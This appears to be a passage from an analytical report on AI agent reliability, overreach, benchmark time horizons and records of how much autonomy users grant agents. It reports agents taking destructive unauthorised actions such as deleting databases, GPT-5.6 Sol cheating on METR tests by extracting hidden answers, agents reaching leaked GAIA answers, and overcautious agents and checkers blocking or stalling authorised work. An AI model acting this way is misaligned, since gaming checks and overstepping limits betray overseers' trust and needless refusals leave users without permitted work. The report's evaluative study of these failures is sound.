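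Most of these results concern stated limits. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 are also fairly recent, and in Yang and colleagues' tasks they often overreached until someone wrote the limits down. Astra may be better at inferring unstated limits, as OpenAI says, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it.

### What asking costs

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured both overreach and unnecessary questions in simulated personnel and server work, because an agent that asked about everything would never overreach but nobody would use it. The agent should have paused in 120 scenarios, where it lacked some information or permission, and gone ahead in another 24, where the user had supplied what was missing.

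They tested the agents with no instructions about pausing, then with written instructions to pause when something was missing, and finally with a checkpoint outside the agent. The checkpoint blocked a tool call if a required detail was missing, if the agent couldn't confirm the state of the system, or if a separate model found that the user hadn't approved the action. Each cell below shows the share of risky actions stopped, followed by the share of authorised tasks completed.

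| Model | No instructions | Written instructions | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o much safer, but it completed only 1 of the 24 authorised tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With the same kind of instructions, GPT-5.4-mini became safer and completed more of the authorised tasks, so a company can't predict the effect without testing its own model.

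For six of the seven models in the study, the checkpoint did better than no instructions on both measures. Llama was the exception. If 50 of every 1,000 requests lacked something important, Llama with the checkpoint would let through about 18 fewer risky actions but fail to complete about 158 more ordinary requests, or roughly nine needless interruptions for each risky action stopped. If an interruption costs $5 worth of time, the checkpoint is worthwhile only if a risky action does more than about $43 of damage on average. That would make sense for customer records but probably not for scratch files. These completion rates are rough because they are based on only 24 authorised tasks.

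Automatic approval can have the same trade-off. The products that Yang and colleagues tested use a second model, instead of a person, to check the agent's actions. When they replaced Claude Code's checker with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, it approved 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions, down from 10. But the improvement came entirely from the new model refusing to answer, which Claude Code treats as a block. The new model also blocked 134 authorised actions in a separate set of 224, up from 23.

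When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same recorded actions with a scope statement, the checkers made fewer errors of both kinds. They approved between 8% and 26% of out-of-scope actions, down from between 67% and 92%, and blocked 2% or 3% of authorised actions, down from between 10% and 42%. The agents also completed more tasks correctly. Claude Code reached the right final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to save notes somewhere it had no permission to write.

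Codex's checker sometimes approved actions even when it had identified them as unauthorised. In one set of trials, it approved 16 of the 30 actions that it had rated low for authorisation and medium for risk. Its stated reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. This may be why automatic review did well in OpenAI's tests of harmful behaviour and badly here, where many of the actions were unauthorised but did not look dangerous.

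Better timing can also make questions less disruptive. OpenAI says that Astra fills in routine gaps itself and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it waits for a reply only on consequential decisions. This design seems sensible, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often Astra asks needlessly or wrongly treats a decision as routine.

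A scope statement also takes effort to write, but its author doesn't have to foresee every mistake. The developer with the test folder could have written "delete only files in this folder", which would have ruled out deleting the customer database even though nobody remembered that the agent could reach it. A list of forbidden actions would probably have omitted the database.

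## Repeated tests of agent reliability

An agent that tidies a folder correctly on Monday may delete the wrong file on Tuesday, even with the same folder and request. Most benchmarks wouldn't reveal this, because they run each task once and report the share that succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore ran the same tasks repeatedly and under slightly altered conditions. They found that capability had risen much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases, a difference they call the capability–reliability gap.

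The researchers tested each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The oldest model came out in early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds, change bookings or cancel flights. The researchers used only 26 of these 50 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Some of the 24 had wrong answers in the key, so an agent's correct answers would be marked wrong.

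Every agent attempted each task five times. To make the five runs as alike as possible, the researchers set the model's randomness to zero where the model allowed it. In separate runs, they used paraphrases of each request, made tools fail 20% of the time, or altered the tools' interfaces, for example by renaming fields and changing date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules.

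### Turning four qualities into numbers

Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent handles the request correctly in four of five runs. Rabanser and colleagues calculate its outcome consistency on that task as

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Here the result is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly, and its overall score is the average across tasks.

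A score of 0.36 can be reasonable for an agent that usually succeeds, because such an agent may still be unlikely to succeed every time. If its true success rate is 80% and the runs are independent, it has only a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of getting five such refunds right in a row, which matters to an airline with five customers waiting. A programmer who can rerun an agent until the tests pass mainly cares about the chance of at least one success, which over five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%.

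An agent that fails a task all five times also gets a perfect consistency score of 1. This makes sense, because a company can learn to keep an agent away from a task it always fails, but it means a consistency score is only useful alongside an accuracy score.

Consistency also covers which actions the agent takes and in what order. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test, but on the next run it tests before editing. It used the same actions equally often, so it scores 1 for its mix of actions. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three steps, so it scores 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33 for their order. Another score measures how much the cost of a task varies between runs. If the typical variation is half the average cost, the score is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

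Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If paraphrasing the requests lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the agent scores 0.9. An agent whose accuracy drops from 20% to 18% gets the same score.

Predictability is about whether the agent's stated confidence is any use. Consider an agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, since it succeeds exactly as often as it says it will. Yet its confidence gives a user no help in finding the 20 failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure this second ability, discrimination, by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give about 0.5. For the overall predictability score they use a form of the Brier score,

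1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always says 80% gets 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84.

The safety score is calculated by multiplying the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Low-, medium- and high-severity violations have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits one low-severity and one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.625 = 0.9875, which is close to perfect even if the high-severity violation was deleting a database. The overall reliability score therefore leaves out safety and averages consistency, predictability and robustness equally.

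### What improved and what barely did

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, gives scores for all 15 agents. The table compares the average scores of the five least accurate agents and the five most accurate. The last column shows how much smaller the most accurate group's shortfall from a perfect score is, as a share of the least accurate group's shortfall.

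| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% | 66% |
| Following rules | 0.85 | 0.97 | 79% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 | 69% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 | 35% |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.89 | 27% |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 | 18% |

In this comparison, three of the five reliability measures (consistency, robustness to paraphrase and discrimination) fell well behind accuracy, while rule-following and calibration kept pace with it. The table compares agents of different ability rather than the same agents over time, but Rabanser and colleagues describe much the same pattern across release dates.

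Outcome consistency is easier to judge as a rate of disagreement. If we pick two of the five runs of a task at random, a score of 0.71 means that one succeeds and the other fails about 18% of the time. At a score of 0.81, the rate falls to about 12%. This is an improvement, but roughly one airline customer in eight could still get a different result by asking again.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. Agents also chose similar actions from run to run but took them in different orders. This variation is acceptable if a company only cares about the result, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

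Agents coped well with failing tools and altered interfaces, with many scores close to 1. Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search and the error grows from there. A misreading does less damage on τ-bench because only a few actions are valid. This weakness differs from the one seen with vague requests in the overreach experiments, because a paraphrase contains the same information as the original.

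Calibration has improved most clearly in Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination on GAIA has hardly improved and has worsened in some recent models. On τ-bench, the paper's main text reports that newer models are getting better at telling their successes from their failures, but captions in the appendix describe most models as no better than chance. The tracker's figures make the appendix's account plausible for at least some models. Its most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54 and a Brier score of 0.81. Giving 80% confidence on every task would have earned it a better Brier score of 0.84.

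If an agent could tell which of its jobs were doubtful, a company could send those to a person and let the agent finish the rest alone. Without that ability, the company has to check everything, check at random or accept the failures. Even a high score would have limited value for irreversible actions, such as deleting records, because the researchers asked for the agent's confidence after it had finished. Testing confidence before each risky action would be more useful, though the agent would have less information at that point.

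The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. However, each agent had only 130 runs (26 tasks with five runs each). An agent that does something disastrous in 1 run out of 200 would have about a 52% chance of completing all 130 without doing so.

### A corrected formula and some leaked answers

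Some published figures from this study are out of date. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier draft, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The range on the tracker is now 0.55 to 0.87. Most of the models are the same, but the formula has changed.

The earlier formula included a statistical correction meant for estimating a wider population from a small sample. With pass-or-fail results, the correction pushed the score below zero whenever the five runs weren't unanimous, and the formula then rounded it up to zero. An agent with four successes in five runs therefore scored 0, the same as one with three, instead of 0.36. Several readers noticed the mistake. The old scores are still meaningful as the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. They show that five near-identical attempts had mixed results on between a quarter and 70% of tasks,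 depending on the model.

The new formula errs slightly in the other direction as an estimate of future behaviour. Over five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time can't split its results evenly, and it would score 0.2 on average. Rabanser and colleagues say they want to describe the runs they observed, and the formula is correct for that purpose.

They also found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. The folder for each task held a file that included the correct answer, some file paths revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and some agents went to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers blocked all three for the final version. They also fixed faults that had made tasks harder than intended, such as a missing component that caused the agent to fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet. A fault like that lowers accuracy but raises consistency,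 since the agent fails every time.

The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all clearly more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't yet cover the next generation, such as GPT-6 Astra, so this study doesn't show whether reliability still lags behind accuracy in the best current models. Astra's result in OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within an authorised target suggests that rule-following, at least, has continued to improve.

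### Objections to the reliability scores

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need separate tests of reliability unless their accuracy is close to 100%. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent fails the same 20 tasks out of 100 every time, a company can identify those tasks and give them to staff, which it can't do if the agent has a 20% chance of failing any task. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

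That range includes the 99.99% that the developer with the customer records needed, so the reply seems right for such jobs. But the scores don't show how far agents are from 99.99% on routine work. Researchers choose benchmark tasks that are hard for current models and replace those tasks once they become easy, so even a rapidly improving agent may keep scoring around 80%. The same agent might file ordinary expense claims with very few errors, but a company would have to test it on those claims to find out.

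Reliability could also be improving slowly only relative to accuracy. The blog post notes that a straight line through the results would reach 100% reliability in three years. Its authors don't believe this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Engineers in other fields would probably agree, but the agents tested are far from 99% reliable, so the data can't test the prediction.

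Some variation is useful. A brainstorming assistant should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. Whether variation helps also depends on whether someone can check and undo the result. A coding agent that fails a test can try again, so one that fails a random fifth of its attempts is much better than one that always fails the same fifth of tasks. But trying again doesn't recover a payment that an agent has sent to the wrong account.

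The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent framework for each. This is a serious limit because one model's overreach varied considerably between frameworks in the experiments by Qu and colleagues. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and Codex, which people use at work. The current results might also overstate reliability, because the study set randomness to zero, and users who want the highest accuracy may need a setting that makes runs vary more.

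The overall score depends partly on its creators' choices, as they acknowledge. They chose the measures before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that showed slow progress, but averaging still affects the result. Every agent on the tracker already scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, so the average rises slowly even when other parts improve. The Brier score has the opposite effect because it tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that always states its true average success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.84 if it succeeds 80% of the time, even if it is no better at spotting its failures. The separate measures are therefore better evidence of a gap than the overall score.

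Rabanser and colleagues also argue that tests like theirs could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release. They didn't test Replit's agent, so this is conjecture. A test would have caught the problem only if it had included a freeze on changes, access to a live database and something that could prompt the agent to break the freeze. They warn, however, that companies could use high reliability scores to justify deploying an agent prematurely. Five runs of a task without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

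### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve of an agent's success rate against those times. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The estimated length of job an agent can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. For GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as *tdko's Shortform* noted at the time (tdo, 2025). People who quote the first figure as the length of job that GPT-5 "can do" are describing jobs it fails about half the time.

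Time horizons have since grown very quickly. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 320 minutes. Five weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

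The 80% horizon would be about seven hours if the working week refers to METR's usual 50% threshold and the ratio between the two thresholds is the same as for GPT-5. This is only a rough guess. The re-analysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

The 50% estimates are also less precise than they look. The suite that METR introduced in January has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

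*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. So we can be fairly confident that horizons are growing fast, but much less confident about how long they are.

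A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Neither threshold is strict enough for irreversible actions. An agent at its 80% horizon fails one task in five, 2,000 times the rate the developer could accept for customer records without a backup. Requiring a lower error rate would shorten the horizon, but METR's data are too sparse to measure success rates of 99% or above.

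A time horizon also doesn't measure what happens when the agent fails. Most failed software tasks probably end with a program that doesn't work, which only wastes time. A successful run can also cause harm, as with the deleted passwords in Qu and colleagues' experiment. Time horizons are meant to measure capability, and a company that treats a week-long horizon as permission to leave an agent alone for a week is misusing them.

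When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic framework. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its early submissions included a program that revealed the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. For a company deciding how much authority to give the agent, the cheating is arguably more informative than the horizon, because it shows the agent going around a restriction to reach its goal.

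### From benchmarks to real work

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, which favours work with a clear right answer. Its November update added tasks that depend more on judgement, and agents did much worse on them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, said these results didn't surprise him.

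Agents' success rates inside OpenAI also vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An OpenAI researcher could learn little about any of these jobs from an overall success rate, and the same model might be reliable enough to work alone on one but not on another.

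*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data from OpenAI and Google to compare performance on real work with performance on benchmarks. Naam estimated METR-style horizons at 80% success from models' scores on an index of benchmarks, and found that they were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as that at Google. A similar calculation for the best models on 1 September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's. This implies that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

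These ratios rest on several conversions, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Real requests can also be impossible or badly described, and an agent that fails such a request isn't necessarily unreliable. But even if the true ratio were 5 rather than 33, a company would be making a serious mistake by relying on the benchmark to decide how long an agent could work alone. Naam's comparison therefore supports the claim that benchmarks overstate how well agents do at work, but it doesn't show whether agents fail because they are inconsistent or because they lack the ability.

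A company can avoid these conversions by giving an agent tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand, but an average grade can still mislead. If an agent averages 82% but every piece of work has flaws that make it unusable as it stands, someone has to review every piece. Models also tend to favour their own output when they judge work. This tendency and the weak discrimination in the Princeton study suggest that asking an agent to review itself won't reliably remove the need for a human reviewer.

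The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that professionals had completed for pay. Reviewers judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. Agents have become much more capable since then.

A large rise on this test would weaken the idea that progress on benchmarks doesn't carry over to paid work. But even an agent that succeeded in 40% of projects would fail at most of them. Those failures matter much more when the agent publishes a logo itself than when a client can reject a bad one first.

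Such a rise also would not show that reliability had caught up, because very different agents could have the same 40% success rate. One might complete the same 40% of projects every time, so a client could learn which kinds of project to give it. Another might have a 40% chance of completing any project, and so only about a 1% chance of completing the same project five times in a row. Repeating each project five times, as Rabanser and colleagues did with their tasks, would show which of the two an agent more closely resembles.

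## Usage records: how much freedom agents are given in practice

No benchmark measures how long people let an agent work unsupervised in ordinary use, or what they give it access to. Companies that sell agents can observe some of this, and in February 2026 Anthropic published its observations in the study that introduced the term "deployment overhang".

The study has two sources of data. The first is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software. The second is Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers run Claude inside their own agents. Those agents do many kinds of work, but Anthropic sees only separate tool calls and cannot reliably join them into sessions. It therefore reports running times for Claude Code and risk scores for the API, but never both for the same agents.

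For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the tool calls, so Claude read each one, along with the instructions and conversation around it, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means nothing bad happens if the action goes wrong, and low autonomy means the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the levels in between and recommends using the scores only to compare actions.

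Even some of the comparisons look odd. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading got an average risk score of 2.2, only slightly above the 1.7 for sending meeting reminders. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, so simulated ones may have lowered the average. But an agent trading real money could do far more damage than one sending unwanted reminders, and a reader who relied on the scores would miss that.

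### How long agents run and who stops them

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, diluting the figures with newcomers, and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

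Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. In Anthropic's view, experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

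That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. The two rates also describe experienced users as a group, so the users who interrupt may not be the ones who auto-approve. And an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

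On the API, Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. When Anthropic checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. So at least about 13% of calls on simple tasks and 33% on complex ones had no human involved. Complex tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, since a faulty compiler can be discarded, while a one-line change to a live system can stop a service.

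### Eight thousand irreversible actions

Anthropic's risk figures come from a random sample of 998,481 API tool calls. In 80% of them the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and in 73% a human appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

That small percentage is still a lot of actions:

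0.008 × 998,481 ≈ 8,000

We can't tell how many of those 8,000 irreversible actions anyone reviewed. The 73% is an average over all the calls, and the roughly 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement could include all 8,000 or none of them. If irreversible actions were supervised at the same rate as other calls, about 2,200 went ahead with nobody involved. The true number could be lower if companies check customer emails more carefully than file edits, or higher if they bought the agent so that nobody has to read the emails.

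"Involved" is also a loose term that could include a person who set the task but never saw the email, so the records may understate how much freedom agents have. They may also overstate it, because a customer's staff may check every message after it leaves Claude and before it goes out, which Anthropic can't see, and some of the calls were probably tests with no real recipient. Nobody knows which error is larger.

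The 0.8% figure is also a poor guide to how many deployments take irreversible actions, because Anthropic sampled calls, not jobs. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 reversible edits in one job, and a customer service agent looks up an order, drafts a reply and sends it in another. Only sending the reply is irreversible, so irreversible actions make up 1 of the 203 calls, or 0.5%, but occur in half of the jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that its method over-represents agents that make many calls in a row.

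Irreversibility is also hard to judge from a transcript, which may not show whether there are backups. The agent at PocketOS, by its own account, thought its deletion would affect only a practice system. A model reading the same transcript could easily have agreed and marked the command as harmless.

### The deployment overhang

These records are the best evidence against the view that people trust agents too early. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but 99.9% of Claude Code's turns ended within about 42 minutes. The longest turns also lengthened smoothly across model releases. If people were handing over as much as the models could manage, those turns should have jumped whenever a better model came out, so the smooth growth suggests that the existing models could already have done more.

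Anthropic's own staff gave Claude Code more freedom between August and December 2025 and got better results. Its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic concedes that the comparison with METR mixes two different measures. METR's five hours is how long a person would need to do the work, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If an agent does five hours of human work in 20 minutes, then at that rate a 42-minute run covers more than ten hours of human work, well beyond METR's estimate.

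OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) has since reported task lengths in the right unit, the time a person would need. By May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had requested at least one task that would take a person over an hour, and 25.6% had requested one that would take over eight hours. A model estimated these lengths, and a single long request is enough for a user to be counted. Still, if a quarter of users have requested a full day's work at least once, users are holding back less than a 42-minute limit implies.

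METR's figure is also for tasks that the agent fails half the time, so users who stop well short of that length may be right to do so. Most of the overhang measured against that figure is freedom that would be unwise to grant.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about giving coding agents more autonomy. Of the responses, 66% mentioned reliable work and 59% mentioned wanting agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Restricting an agent because its mistakes can't be undone is sensible, and a more capable model wouldn't remove that reason.

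Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells the agent and longer runs generally increase usage. It did publish most of the caveats that weaken its case, including the finding that Claude overestimates human involvement. The internal figures deserve more suspicion than the public ones because they describe Anthropic employees using their employer's product, and because fewer interventions could mean either that the agent needed less help or that people were paying less attention.

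The more basic trouble is that an average can't rule out premature trust. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and tests support leaving it alone for an hour with files that have backups. At 990 of them, someone checks on it every minute. The other ten let it run for two hours with the key to a production database. The average run then lasts

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 120 ≈ 2.2 minutes

which is far below the hour that the tests support. There is a large overhang, and ten companies have also trusted the agent too early. Nor does a short run guarantee safety, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, a fifth of the median Claude Code turn.

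Anthropic's published averages would also hide the ten companies in other ways. Its risk scores are averages over groups of similar actions, and its system drops any group with data from too few customers, so an unusual and dangerous use may never appear. Anthropic warns that the reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

So the overhang argument refutes the claim that people generally push agents to the limit of their abilities, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular agent's authority goes beyond what somebody has verified.

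### Independent records of coding sessions

Outside researchers have since found running times broadly consistent with Anthropic's. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them publicly. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

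The open-source sessions differ from Anthropic's findings on who stops the work more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it pauses more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. In the open-source sessions, Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5%. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since Anthropic counts pauses to offer a choice between approaches or to ask for a missing password. The users also differ, because people who publish their sessions are unlikely to be typical. Even with these caveats, it would be unwise to count on the agent to stop itself.

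The interruption rate held steady over time, so there is no sign in these data that people were compensating for greater autonomy by stepping in more. Much more often, they waited until the agent had finished and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure, which they did after about 46% of prompts. Responding afterwards works for unreleased code, but it is too late when the agent has deleted a database.

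The share of coding sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to ask for guidance.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* studied Claude Code use at companies that buy its parent firm's analytics software. It puts the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Long runs can include idle time, and one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish. When Claude Opus 4.7 arrived, its longest runs briefly exceeded 150 minutes and then settled near 90, within the range of the previous model. This looks less smooth than the trend Anthropic described,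 and suggests that some users test the limits of a new model straight away.

Running time has little to do with how much freedom people give agents. METR's estimate for the best models has risen eightfold, from about five hours to about a working week, while the longest turns have perhaps doubled. The February comparison would therefore now imply an enormous overhang, even though by other measures the freedom people give agents has grown a great deal.

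### Approval gives way to automatic review

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many users were approving prompts without reading them, though the high rate could also mean that nearly all the requests were fine.

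A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. By June, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow the agent to run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything the user could do. A developer who writes such a rule to avoid repeatedly approving the same test script may not notice how much else it permits.

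On 14 August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions for individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Users can still choose to approve actions by hand. In October Anthropic announced that it would make the same change in most of its other Claude apps.

Its competitors had already made similar changes. OpenAI introduced automatic review for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an alternative to asking users for frequent approval or giving the agent full access. The code editor Cursor made a similar system the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user even once.

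This is the biggest change since February. The earlier figures showed individual users gradually choosing to approve fewer actions themselves. Now the seller makes that choice for everyone who keeps the default, including people in their first session. This trust is premature only if the automatic check is worse than the evidence suggests, and Anthropic says the check catches more dangerous commands than people do. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but people who accept the default without reading that advice won't know to do so.

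People still keep some control over agents. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, 13 times the rejection rate for single commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division between planning and execution in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

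This division of labour is sensible for most work, but several of the reported disasters came from decisions about how to do the job. At PocketOS, a review of the plan would have found nothing wrong, because the agent chose the deletion only after it hit a problem.

### More power to change things

Most company records measure agents' autonomy but not their authority. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, comes closer. It covers 177,436 publicly available tools that developers built for agents, and classes each by whether it lets the agent read information, analyse it or change something. Tools that let agents change things rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

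Stein estimated use from downloads, so the study doesn't show how often agents called the tools or with what permissions. Most of the tools that change things support medium-stakes work such as editing files, and software accounts for 90% of downloads. Financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. Even so, the study measures the same thing at two dates, and the direction of change is clear.

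Work on live systems has grown as well. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% in seven months, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Mistakes in a running system usually do more harm than mistakes in a draft, so the harm from an average failure has probably risen, although nobody has measured it.

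### Many agents per person

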